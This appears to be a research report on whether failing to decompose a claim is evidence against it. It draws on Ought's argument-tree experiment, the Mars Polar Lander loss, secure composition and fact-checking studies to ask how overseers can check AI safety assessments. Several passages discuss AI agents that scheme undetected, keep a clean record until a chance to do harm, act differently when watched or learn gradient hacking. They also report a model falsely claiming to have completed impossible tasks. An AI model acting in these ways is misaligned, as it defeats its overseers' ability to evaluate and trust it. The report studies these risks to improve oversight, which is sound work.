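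Byrnes compares this to a team meeting where someone who tried an idea last week without success sits quietly until a colleague suggests it, then speaks up. He likens doing one of the small, separate tasks in Ought's factored cognition to presenting a report and leaving the room, so that anything the speaker would have said later is lost.

Byrnes had a similar experience with design work. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but only if they constantly explain things to each other until their understanding overlaps heavily. He expects that 100 people with a tenth of the time each would fail completely. On one job he ended up working on algorithms, laser specifications, chip specifications and user requirements, though he was not the best person for any of them. Sometimes the best way to fix a laser problem was to change the algorithm. Byrnes calls himself only "cautiously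 pessimistic" about factored cognition and thinks it is worth trying.

If he is right, an expert is confident in a sound design partly because they looked at the whole thing and nothing seemed wrong. This is hard to break into steps, because nobody can list all the faults they would have noticed. Yet a side-warrant often requires something close to that list, as when Bloomfield and Rushby's engineer has to state that three threats to a software test are the only ones.

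### Knowing more than one can explain

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) points out that people who can ride a bicycle usually can't say how they keep their balance. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge.

For example, almost anyone can recognise a bus in a picture at a glance, but it is surprisingly hard to justify that judgement in steps. We might say that the vehicle is long and has rows of windows and a door near the front. A tram may have all of these, and a bus seen from behind may show none. Even if we added more features, we would still be surer that it is a bus than that our list is right. Justifying "that is a window" is also no easier than justifying "that is a bus", and no simple rule combines the features into an answer.

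*Intuition*, an essay on factored cognition, argues that people can't explain how they do nearly all of their thinking. They don't know how they catch a ball or recall the answer to a simple multiplication, but they talk of intuition only when a result is impressive and they can't explain it afterwards. The essay discusses a hard case raised by Shah, that of the mathematician Ramanujan, who asked himself what form an answer should take and then had it. It calls such abilities "primitives" because the person who has one can't divide it further. People acquire primitives mostly through talent and long experience, so an overseer can't pick up an expert's by asking a few subquestions.

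An overseer who can see the bus doesn't need the steps for recognising it. The difficulty arises when an expert or an AI system can recognise something that the overseer can't. *Debate update*, a report on research into AI debate, describes an honest debater who knows that any flaw in an argument would have been found. The debater may know this from having seen many examples, but have no way to convey this knowledge to the judge.

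In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when experts' intuitive judgements deserve trust. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts' successes, and Kahneman had spent much of his showing how intuition fails. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that such judgements deserve trust only if the subject is regular enough to predict and the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. How confident the expert feels is not a reliable guide.

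Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers questioned them closely about particular incidents, they identified a range of cues. Some of these cues were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The nurses' judgement was already sound before the interviews, and it resisted splitting only until researchers used a suitable method of questioning.

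As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless. The nurses' predictions were more accurate, but he and the nurses would probably have struggled equally to justify their judgements in steps, so that difficulty would not have helped an overseer decide whom to believe.

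Kahneman and Klein describe another study that is a problem for anyone who defends unsplit judgement in general. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from a personality test with 11 scales. He then fitted a weighted sum of the scales to each clinician's answers. The clinicians were inconsistent, and what they added to this crude split of the judgement was mostly noise, so the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

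The judgement that an AI agent is not scheming meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions poorly. An expert would need to have seen many agents, some of them scheming, and to have learned afterwards which ones were. But when an agent schemes successfully, nobody finds out. People may well have a tacit sense that an agent is safe, but so far it looks more like Kahneman's confidence in his candidates than like the nurses' skill.

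### Checking a claim without splitting it

If a claim can't be split, the overseer can still test outcomes. This is easy for a system that recognises buses, since anyone can compare its labels with thousands of pictures. It works much less well for rare disasters, because after n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. RobotCorp, the fictional company with the coding agent, wanted the chance of unacceptable harm over three months to be under 1 in 10,000. Showing this from outcomes alone would take about 30,000 separate three-month deployments without such harm, or 7,500 years of operation. The trials would also have to resemble later use, and the agent would have to behave the same way whether or not it knew it was being watched.

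A track record takes less effort to gather because the work has already happened, but the arithmetic is no more favorable. Suppose one adviser never makes a catastrophic mistake and another makes one in every 1,000 decisions. After 100 decisions, the second still has a 90% chance of a perfect record, so a perfect record hardly distinguishes them. An agent waiting for a valuable opportunity to do harm would also have a perfect record until the opportunity came.

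The overseer can also question the system. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when questioning lets a person accept a language model's claim without seeing how the model reached it. In their example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant records, and checks them against the originals. If there are J requirements and the schedule has a conflict, a correctly executed check catches it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model answers.

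If the organiser carries out a check correctly with probability c, a flawed schedule passes one check with probability at most 1 − c/J, where J is the number of requirements. The organiser rejects the schedule at the first failed check, and accepts it once it has passed enough checks to bring the probability of accepting a flawed schedule below a chosen limit. With 100 requirements, c at 90% and a limit of 5%, the schedule must pass 332 checks. An organiser with time for only 20 could accept a schedule with one conflict about 83% of the time. Longer reviews also make the organiser more likely to reject a sound schedule by mistake.

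This method still involves some splitting, because someone has to write the complete list of requirements, but it does not split the model's reasoning. Some subjects need even less splitting. To check a claimed product C of two matrices A and B, the verifier picks a random column x of zeros and ones and compares A(Bx) with Cx. If even one entry of C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, so the chance that the error goes undetected in five such checks is at most 1 in 32. Each check can detect so much because a random x covers about half of C's entries at once. Few safety claims have such a structure. If a fault appears in one situation in a million and the overseer can only sample situations at random, catching it with 95% probability takes about 3 million checks, even if the overseer never makes a mistake.

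Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model questioned another's answers to difficult multiple-choice questions. The answering model supplied checkable subclaims, and the questioner challenged the weakest part. The results allow a rough likelihood ratio for answers that were not accepted in their original form, although the simulations did not quite test splitting and involved no humans.

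| Questions | Answering model and questioner | Wrong answers that failed | Right answers that failed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 47 (85%) | 50 of 151 (33%) | 2.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 283 of 417 (68%) | 72 of 96 (75%) | 0.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 188 of 298 (63%) | 57 of 215 (27%) | 2.4 |

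On the first set of questions, an answer's failure was a useful warning that it was wrong. With the same two models on a harder set, right answers failed about as often as wrong ones, so failure was no longer a useful warning. A different pair of models did much better on the same hard questions. We would expect this if failure depended heavily on which models answered and questioned, but both models changed at once, so the results don't show which mattered more.

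Zhang and colleagues stress that a verifier's rejection of a claim doesn't show the claim to be false. Defenders of this second view must grant that the overseer may still be right to reject such a claim. Suppose an AI agent correctly judges that its successor is not scheming, based on patterns across thousands of training runs, but can't put those patterns into words. The overseer can't wait for the outcome, the agent's record comes from easier cases, and nobody can list everything that would have to be true for the judgment to hold. Another agent could be just as confident and wrong, and the overseer couldn't tell the two apart.

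## The view that cleanly split claims can hide more danger

In the invented example of 100 submissions, only 3% of those that split cleanly were flawed. But if the overseer examined the ones that resisted splitting closely enough to catch every flaw, all the harm would come from the two flawed submissions that split cleanly. People who hold this third view think such misses are the harmful errors. They also doubt that checking each part more carefully would prevent many of them, because the danger often comes from how the parts combine.

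### Parts that work as specified

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system, so nobody can establish it one component at a time. In what she calls component interaction accidents, every component meets its specification but the combination is still dangerous. One of her examples is Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost during its descent to Mars on 3 December 1999.

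*Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, a 2000 report by a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reconstructs the likely cause of the lander's loss. Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row from the same leg.

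The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, and in tests the movement usually set off a false signal lasting between 5 and 33 milliseconds. Any signal of 20 milliseconds or more would produce two positive readings, and the software would then record a touchdown and never clear it. At 40 metres the software checked for sensors that were stuck on, but the false signal had ended by then, so every sensor looked healthy. The software then began to act on recorded touchdowns, found one, and stopped the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at more than 70 kilometres an hour. Nobody can confirm this account because the lander sent back no data during the descent.

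Engineers had several chances to find the fault. The requirements for the whole system said that the software must not use the sensor data until the lander was near the ground, but the separate list of software requirements omitted this. Testers checked the software against the shorter list, and it passed. They also simulated a sensor that was permanently on, which the software correctly ignored. A leg test in June 1997 revealed the false signals, but reviewers did not consider them at the touchdown code review two weeks later, which the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend. A year later the team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a wiring error hid the sensors' signals, and the team fixed the wiring without repeating the test. Nobody found the fault until a test engineer working on the next lander pressed a button too early and saw the engines cut out.

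Leveson says that the legs and the software both did what their requirements specified. The software did meet the list of requirements that the programmers worked from, but it broke the original requirement for the whole system. Somebody had split that requirement into smaller ones that didn't guarantee it, and all the later checks used the smaller ones.

Other spacecraft have had accidents like the lander's. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* examines five accidents from the late 1990s and finds that in most of them the components worked to specification. In one of the five, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a wrong constant in the flight software. Several people had worked on the process for producing such constants, but each fully understood only their own part.

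In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow offers an explanation of why some systems are prone to such accidents. In an interactively complex system, the parts can affect one another in unplanned ways. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads before anyone can step in. On the lander, for example, the 50-millisecond limit left no time for a person to question the signal. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant came from four failures. Three of them had happened before, and staff could easily have handled any of the four alone. An assembly line also has many parts, but a breakdown in the middle doesn't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. We can therefore learn much more about an assembly line than about a nuclear plant by checking the parts.

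Perrow thinks accidents are inevitable in systems with both features. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call this too pessimistic because designers can often loosen the coupling. Air traffic control, for instance, divides the sky into sectors with a few carefully controlled handovers and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct mistakes. Splitting works well there because engineers designed the system for it.

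This evidence doesn't show how often a clean split hides a disaster. Leveson chose her five cases because something had gone wrong. Perrow himself says accidents from interactions are rare and ordinary component failures are far more frequent. He also complains that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident never look at the plants that had A and B and no accident. Without data on those plants, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio.

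### Two secure machines that leak together

Computer security offers cleaner examples, because researchers can prove that each part has a property and that the combination lacks it. One such property is that outsiders who see only a system's public output can't deduce anything about its secret input, because any public output is compatible with any secret input. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, examined whether secrecy properties like this still hold when someone connects two systems, and some do not.

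In a made-up example, machines A and B handle secret messages. Each sends a random number of messages and, at the end of the day, publicly announces whether the total it sent and received was odd or even. On its own, A doesn't reveal whether it received an odd or even number, because an odd total could mean that it received an odd number and sent an even number, or the reverse. The same is true of B.

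Now suppose an engineer connects the machines so that A and B send all their messages to each other, and A also receives messages from a secret client. One day the client sends one message, A sends four and B sends two. A's total is 7 and B's is 6, so A announces "odd" and B announces "even". The six messages between the machines appear in both totals, so the announcements differ exactly when the client has sent an odd number of messages. If the client sends one message when a merger is going ahead and none when it isn't, anyone who hears both announcements can tell whether the merger is going ahead. An inspector who examined A and B separately would have found nothing wrong with either.

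This leak depends on messages flowing in both directions. If B sent its messages to some other secret recipient, its total would include a random number that A's did not, and comparing the announcements would reveal nothing. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that a property called non-interference still holds when systems are connected, as long as there is no such feedback. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found that most of a family of secrecy properties survive when one system feeds another. Feedback often destroys these properties, though a few stricter ones survive it.

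McLean also points out that removing some of a secure system's possible behaviours can make it insecure. For example, if A always sent an even number of messages, its announcement would reveal whether it had received an odd number, even though A could already send an even number on any given day. Secrecy depends on what else the system might have done, so an inspector can't confirm it by watching one day's messages.

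Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* (2014), show that two programs can each meet the secrecy condition that several practical tools enforce and still be insecure when run side by side. A harmful purpose can also be spread over parts that each look harmless. SoS-VO's *Secure Composition of Systems and Policies* warns that adversaries have exploited interactions between components in many real systems.

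### Research that nobody can easily check

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect similar trouble when AI agents do alignment research. They are concerned with safety assessments that look convincing but are wrong, even though nobody set out to deceive anyone. They set aside cases where the agents sabotage the work, and cases where everyone knows that nobody has found a way to align the next agent.

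They divide research tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones, with a spectrum in between. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, lacks such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, like recognising a bus. They are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong. A majority vote among ten reviewers may correct unrelated mistakes, but not a mistake that all ten share.

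Alignment research has many fuzzy tasks because researchers can't directly measure whether an agent will do something harmful once deployed. Putting the agent in a position to cause serious harm would be a reckless test, so they use stand-ins, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results apply to the agent. Physicists also made large errors of judgement, such as their long belief in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. They abandoned the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and special relativity in 1905, and the mistake harmed nobody. But an overoptimistic safety assessment may cause a disaster before anyone corrects it.

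Bowkis and colleagues expect some errors to occur within a single piece of research. For example, a research agent might put a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested could see the name. The code would run and the statistics could be correct, but the file name would reveal the test's purpose to the model. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer may not think to check for it. Agents may also design their own measures of alignment, and a flaw in one measure would affect every later paper that relied on it. Agents can write papers faster than people can read them, so reviewers may have to hurry.

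This argument is mostly about future systems. Bowkis and colleagues cite errors by current models, such as GPT-5.5, which falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have completed impossible coding tasks. But they acknowledge that many such errors are relatively easy to catch for now. We also cannot infer from these examples how many errors people have missed.

### The arithmetic of ten papers

Other errors arise only when someone combines the papers, such as the ten that support the safety assessment of the next agent. Bowkis and colleagues give no numbers for that example, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading, meaning that its method would clear a scheming agent. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million.

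Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of agent behaviour. The theory has a 10% chance of being false, and if it is, every paper misleads. If it is true, each paper has about an 11% chance of misleading for some reason of its own, so each paper's overall chance of misleading is still 20%.

| Number of papers | Chance that all mislead if independent | Chance that all mislead if they share the theory |
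|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10% |

With ten papers, the two risks differ by a factor of about a million. The first row is the same in both columns, so a reviewer could know exactly how reliable each paper is and still not know which column applies. Adding more papers of the same kind would hardly help, because the risk in the last column can't fall below 10%.

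The difference could easily decide whether the developer deploys the agent. Suppose the reviewer initially thinks there is a 20% chance the next agent is scheming, and that all ten papers would always clear an agent that isn't. After ten favourable papers, the chance falls to about 1 in 39 million if the papers are independent, but only to about 1 in 41 if they share the theory.

Being fairly sure that the papers are independent is not enough either. A reviewer who is 99% sure must still allow for a 1% chance that they share such a theory. Multiplied by the 10% chance that the theory is false, this gives a risk of one in a thousand, about 10,000 times the risk for independent papers. Nearly all the remaining danger then comes from the possibility that the reviewer has missed a shared theory.

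Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of such dependence. Agents may share weights and training data, human reviewers may share biases, and the papers may share methods and assumptions. Engineers have run into the same problem. The Ariane 5 rocket that exploded in 1996 carried a backup guidance computer, but Leveson notes that the backup shut down while processing the same unexpected input as the main computer. It protected the rocket against random hardware faults, but not against a design mistake that both computers shared.

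Dependence can also be hard to see in the data. Suppose three papers each have a 50% chance of being misleading. The first two are independent, and the third is misleading exactly when the first two are both misleading or both sound. A reviewer who compared any two papers would find no correlation, but all three would be misleading a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth if they were fully independent. Real papers are unlikely to fit such a neat pattern.

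### Why the answers don't add up

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing oversight methods, such as debate, could handle the ten papers. These methods assume that one person can answer each small question correctly and that a simple rule combines the answers. A judge can reject a deductive argument after finding that one essential step fails, but with the ten papers, the total may be wrong even if every answer is a correct probability.

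The ten individual probabilities don't determine the chance that all ten papers mislead. If each is 20%, that chance could be anything from zero to 20%. Describing every combination of success and failure takes 1,023 probabilities for ten papers and over a million for twenty. People couldn't realistically estimate them all, especially as each estimate would itself be a fuzzy judgement.

Safety engineers can partly remedy this with Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show which uncertainties depend on which others. In the example above, a diagram with the theory at the top and the ten papers below it needs only three numbers: the chance that the theory is false, the chance that a paper misleads if the theory is true, and the chance that a paper misleads if the theory is false. But the diagram shows only the dependencies that the people who drew it thought of. An assessor could also rely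 on fewer papers, which leaves fewer connections to consider. But if an agent picks the papers, the assessor has to trust its judgement about which ones matter.

### Whether a demanding reviewer would notice

Defenders of splitting can reasonably reply that these cases are an argument for stricter splitting. In each case the parts passed, but nobody had justified the step that joined them, so a demanding reviewer would have counted the split as a failure. The side-warrants that Bloomfield and Rushby ask for are meant to make reviewers examine that step.

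The reply works fairly well for Mars Polar Lander. A reviewer could have found the missing sentence by comparing the system requirements with the software requirements line by line, without knowing anything about false signals. But the reviewer might still have thought the sentence was safe to leave out, because its purpose wasn't stated. The reply also works for the two machines if the reviewer knows the theory. That reviewer would ask for proof that secrecy still holds once the machines are connected, or for a stricter property that always holds after connection. A reviewer who didn't know the theory might approve the claims after seeing two valid proofs.

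It works much less well for the ten papers. The side-warrant would have to be that the papers share no assumption that might be false. Reviewers can list each paper's stated assumptions and look for overlaps, which should catch papers that all use the same technique. But some assumptions go unstated because everyone in the field, including the reviewers, holds them. Asking another copy of the agent to look for them may not help, since it has the same weights and may have the same blind spots. RobotCorp's safety case faced a similar objection, that the different properties of its code oversight might all fail together.

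A dependence can also appear after the review. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns gradient hacking, or manipulating its own training. Papers that had treated gradient hacking as out of scope would then all fail at once, even if the reviewer was right to treat them as independent at the time.

If reviewers reject every assessment until someone rules out hidden dependence, they will probably reject all of them. Sound and flawed submissions would then resist decomposition equally often, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and resistance would not help distinguish them. But if reviewers accept any assessment in which they see no dependence, they will count claims with unnoticed dependence as clean splits. We could still say that those claims resist decomposition, but the overseer would get no warning.

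Searching for shared assumptions is still worthwhile. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the ten papers share a theory like the one above, and that reviewers would find it half the time if they did. If they search and find nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. The risk that all ten papers mislead then falls from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 190, which is still far higher than the one in ten million that the papers seemed to imply. The reviewers could do better by asking for evidence that relies on different theories and methods, though they would still have to judge how different the theories are.

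The strongest version of this third view is that a claim is more likely to be flawed if it splits cleanly. That would require a likelihood ratio below 1, and neither the accidents nor the theory establishes one. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could measure how often reviewers miss errors. One team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another would try to find them with AI assistance. But the first team can only plant errors it has thought of, so the results might underestimate how often reviewers miss an assumption that everyone shares.

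## Whether failed splits separate false claims from true ones

Researchers can measure how much a failed split reveals by taking claims they know to be true or false, having people check the parts, and counting how many claims of each kind fail. Ought did this with human judges in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, published in January 2020. The experiment was small and exploratory, but it remains the most direct measurement of how often true and false claims fail this kind of check.

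### Judging film reviews one step at a time

In each trial an expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, and this judgment served as the correct answer. The expert then built an argument tree for the claim, even if it was false, in which subclaims supported the claim and short quotations from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, picked out quotations that might rebut each step.

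The judges did not see the review, and they assessed each step without seeing the rest of the tree. Some were told to assume that all the subclaims were true and estimate how likely the top claim was to be true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. A claim counted as true only if every step in its tree passed.

The analysis covers 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, whose full trees averaged 4.2 steps. Ought collected 2,722 judgements, 1,552 of them about these full trees. For the rest, judges saw either the claim alone or the claim with a few quotations and no subclaims. Judges who saw the claim alone gave a median estimate of 50% for true and false claims alike, so any success in telling them apart must have come from the arguments.

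### What a failure was worth

Several people judged each step, and Ought combined their estimates into one verdict. For the full trees, it used the 1st percentile of the estimates, which is practically the lowest one, and failed the step if this was under 23%. A single very doubtful judge could therefore fail a whole tree.

Under this rule, 24 of the 25 false claims failed, but so did 14 of the 24 true ones. (Ought calls those 14 "false negatives"; this report calls them false alarms.) The likelihood ratio is 96% divided by 58%, or about 1.6. If 5% of all claims are false, a claim that fails has only about an 8% chance of being false. For the version without subclaims the ratio is about 1.4, and Ought could not tell whether the two versions really differed.

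Passing was much more informative than failing. Ten true claims passed and only one false one did, so a pass would lower a 5% chance that a claim is false to about 0.5%. This is some support for trusting a claim more when it splits well, even though failing to split well is only weak evidence against it. But Ought had chosen the rule to make passes reliable, and if a second false claim had passed, the 0.5% would have been about 1%.

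Failures were much worse in ten of the trees, where at least one step had a 25th-percentile estimate below 25%. This means that roughly a quarter or more of the judges gave that step less than a 25% chance of being true. Nine of those ten trees were for false claims.

| What happened to the tree | False claims (of 25) | True claims (of 24) | Ratio | A 5% chance of falsity becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
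| It failed | 24 | 14 | 1.6 | 8% |
| It had a step that about a quarter of judges rated below 25% | 9 | 1 | 8.6 | 31% |
| It failed without such a step | 15 | 13 | 1.1 | 5.5% |

The last row counts all ten of those trees among the 38 failures, which is almost certainly correct because one very low estimate was enough to make a tree fail. If so, nearly all the information in the failures came from these ten trees, in which several people objected to the same step. When a tree failed without such a shared objection, the overseer would have learned almost nothing.

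This suggests that an overseer should care more about whether anyone can identify the wrong step than about whether the argument failed. However, both rules apply the same test, and the second only requires more agreement before it counts a step as bad. The second rule also finds only 9 of the 25 false claims, so an overseer who relied on it alone would miss the other 16.

### How firm the numbers are

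The ratio of 8.6 is very uncertain because there are so few trees. If one more true claim had contained such a step, the ratio would have been 4.3. The contrast between the two kinds of failure is a little better supported. If we drew ten of the 38 failures at random, nine or more would be false claims only about 4% of the time. But Ought chose its percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data, which makes a striking contrast easier to find.

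Other settings give weaker warnings. If each step's 25th-percentile estimate must exceed 50%, half of the true claims fail, and so do 16 or 17 of the false ones. The count is uncertain because Ought's text describes nine false claims that passed at this setting, while the precision in its table implies eight. The ratio is therefore 1.3 or 1.4. If the median estimate must exceed 75%, the ratio is 1.1.

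The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps and tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. The instructions changed slightly during the experiment. Many people also judged more than one step of the same tree, although Ought excluded judgements from those who said this had influenced them.

The claims were not a fair sample either, because Ought's employees wrote both the claims and the trees, and they looked for claims that a small tree could support well. Even so, when Ought reviewed the errors at the 50% setting, it found five claims labelled true that were arguably not true and three labelled false that were arguably not false. Excluding those eight would raise the ratio from 1.3 to about 2.0, but this is too generous, because nobody looked for similar problems among the claims that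 the judges got right.

### Why true claims failed and false ones passed

At the 50% setting, 12 true claims failed. In six of these cases the evidence was ambiguous or indirect, so it was hard to build a convincing small tree. One review, for example, has a paragraph on what a woman named Ruth puts up with: an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a pickup truck blowing smoke in a traffic jam, and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her book. None of these sentences is much evidence of whether the film is good. The paragraph as a whole is clearly favourable, but a judge can't tell that from a 200-character quotation.

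A larger tree might have helped there. In eight of the 12 cases, mistakes by the experts who built the trees also contributed substantially. These false alarms fit the view that claims often resist splitting because of their subject or whoever is splitting them.

In eight of the nine false claims that passed, by contrast, the judges did not notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. Its subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, emphasised its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. None of the subclaims linked the excitement to the politics, and the reviewer was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

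This is a missing side-warrant, and the judges overlooked it even though they had to estimate how likely the claim was if all its subclaims were true. The second expert could rebut only with quotations from the review, so they could contradict a claim but not point out that nobody had supported it. Ought proposed letting rebutters explain the flaw in their own words, but had not yet tried it.

Because every step must pass, larger trees produce more false alarms. If judges wrongly failed 19% of sound steps, with errors independent across steps, about 59% of true claims would fail at 4.2 steps, which almost exactly matches the observed rate. At 20 steps, more than 98% would fail, and the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1.02 even if every false claim failed too.

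Language models show the same effect. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026), models assessed clinical trials by answering linked questions, ten of which had to follow from earlier answers. One model followed the required logic on 81% of these questions, but it did so on all ten for only 9% of the trials. For another model, the figures were 98.9% and 89%. So large trees are useful only if the checks on single steps are very reliable.

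### When splitting helps an automated fact-checker

Many automated fact-checkers split a text into small claims, look for evidence on each, and combine the verdicts. Tests of these systems are much larger than Ought's. Most of these tests measure whether splitting makes the final verdict more accurate, rather than how well a failed split separates false claims from true ones, but both depend on how often splitting causes false alarms and misses.

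Splitting should help most when one false part is hidden among true ones. *When Verification Fails* (2026) found that models of various families and sizes tend to accept a claim when its most prominent part is supported, even if the evidence contradicts a less prominent part. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), models also accepted multipart claims on partial evidence when the splitter had left those claims whole. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a claim about neurons whose verdict depended on one of its three parts. The checker got the verdict right only after judging that part separately. This works if one refuted part is enough to refute the whole claim. A majority vote would have accepted the claim, because the other two parts were supported.

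Whether the benefit of splitting a claim outweighs the errors it introduces depends largely on the checker. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) compared several ways of splitting claims, using checkers of different strength. One method split short claims from Wikipedia into about four parts each. With this method, accuracy averaged over supported and unsupported claims rose from 54.8% to 56.9% for a weak checker but fell from 80.0% to 71.1% for a strong one.

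Their explanation is a simple trade-off. Let A(w) be the checker's accuracy on whole claims, A(p) its accuracy on the parts, e the chance of an error from searching for evidence once, and E the combined chance of error from splitting and from all the extra searches. Splitting helps if

A(p) × (1 − E) > A(w) × (1 − e).

Suppose e is 2% and E is 10%. If a weak checker judges 60% of whole claims and 75% of parts correctly, splitting claims raises its accuracy from 59% to 68%. If a strong checker judges 90% of whole claims and 93% of parts correctly, splitting lowers its accuracy from 88% to 84%, because it had little room to improve.

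Splitting has more room to help when texts are longer. When Hu and colleagues added the preceding sentences to each Wikipedia claim, the strong checker's accuracy without splitting fell to 55.5%, and all three ways of splitting now helped, though by at most one percentage point. An overseer with ten research papers to check is in this position, because the papers together are far too hard to judge directly. The small gains are not very encouraging, but the checkers were from 2024 and also had to find their own evidence.

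In the same tests, accuracy tended to peak when there were no more parts than sentences. Finer splits repeated content, dropped context or changed the meaning. Asking a model to look for these faults and redo the split raised accuracy on one set of chatbot answers from 57.9% to 67.0%, so some of the errors came from the particular split.

### Bad splits and missing context

In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) give a clearer case of the splitting method being at fault. They had small language models split every claim into the same six slots: who, what, when, where, why and how. On short factual claims, this lowered one model's accuracy from 88.7% to 61.1%. When the model instead split each claim into however many facts it contained, accuracy on the same claims rose to 93.3%. An overseer who had tried only the six-slot method would have wrongly concluded that the problem was in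 the claims.

Separate pieces of evidence could also fill all six slots even when the claim was false. One document might show that a minister gave a speech in May and another that she visited Paris, while none shows that she gave a speech in Paris in May. Dey and Collomosse therefore had the model check the quoted evidence against the full claim before giving a verdict. Where rigid splitting had lowered accuracy, this check recovered about half of the loss.

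Even perfect answers about the parts may not be enough to tell whether the whole claim is true. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 subclaims, and human annotators marked the right verdict and the relevant evidence for each. With both, a language model's accuracy, averaged over true and false rumours, rose only from 61% without splitting to about 66%. Since the model already had the annotators' answer to every part, its remaining errors were mostly in combining them. When it had the evidence for each subclaim but no verdicts, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was slightly lower than without splitting. When the evidence for the whole claim was repeated after every subclaim, splitting didn't clearly help on the rumours and substantially hurt performance on another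 set of claims.

Models struggle with omissions much as Ought's judges did. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked models to compare answers with a reference text. Some answers contained only half of the reference's content. When GPT-4.1 split the answer into claims and checked each one, it recognised 16% of these answers as incomplete, because everything in them was correct. When it split the reference instead and looked for each item in the answer, it recognised 87%. The same change raised Claude Opus 4.6's rate from 56% to 95%. For answers that repeated common misconceptions, splitting the answer worked at least as well as judging it whole.

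A reviewer could check a safety assessment the same way, by listing what a sound assessment must contain and looking for each item. This requires a complete list, which fact-checkers can take from a reference text but safety reviewers mostly can't. The method can also be too strict. In a small sample that Zhang labelled by hand, splitting the reference did worst because some incomplete answers counted as good enough.

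### Trees, false alarms and bad steps

*ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the system most similar to Ought's trees. One language model writes arguments for and against a claim, and a judge model compares them in pairs. On medical claims, half of them true, a small model was right 51.4% of the time when asked directly and 65.0% with a tree judged by a much larger model. When the small model judged its own arguments, it reached only 53.7%, so most of the gain came from the better judge. The large model did worse with a tree (69.0%) than when asked directly (76.0%). A second layer of arguments lowered its accuracy to 56.0%, although Ought had hoped that deeper trees would be more accurate.

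A Delft University thesis, *Improving reasoning of Large Language Models for fact checking real-world complex claims*, addresses false alarms more directly. It found that splitting helped with claims whose parts pointed in different directions but could lower accuracy on straightforward claims, especially true ones. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting also hurt with numerical claims, because some subquestions led the model away from the relevant facts. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting hardly affected GPT-4's performance. A survey of the field, *SoK* (2026), calls the evidence "explicitly mixed" and found no criterion in the work it covers that guarantees splitting preserves a claim's truth.

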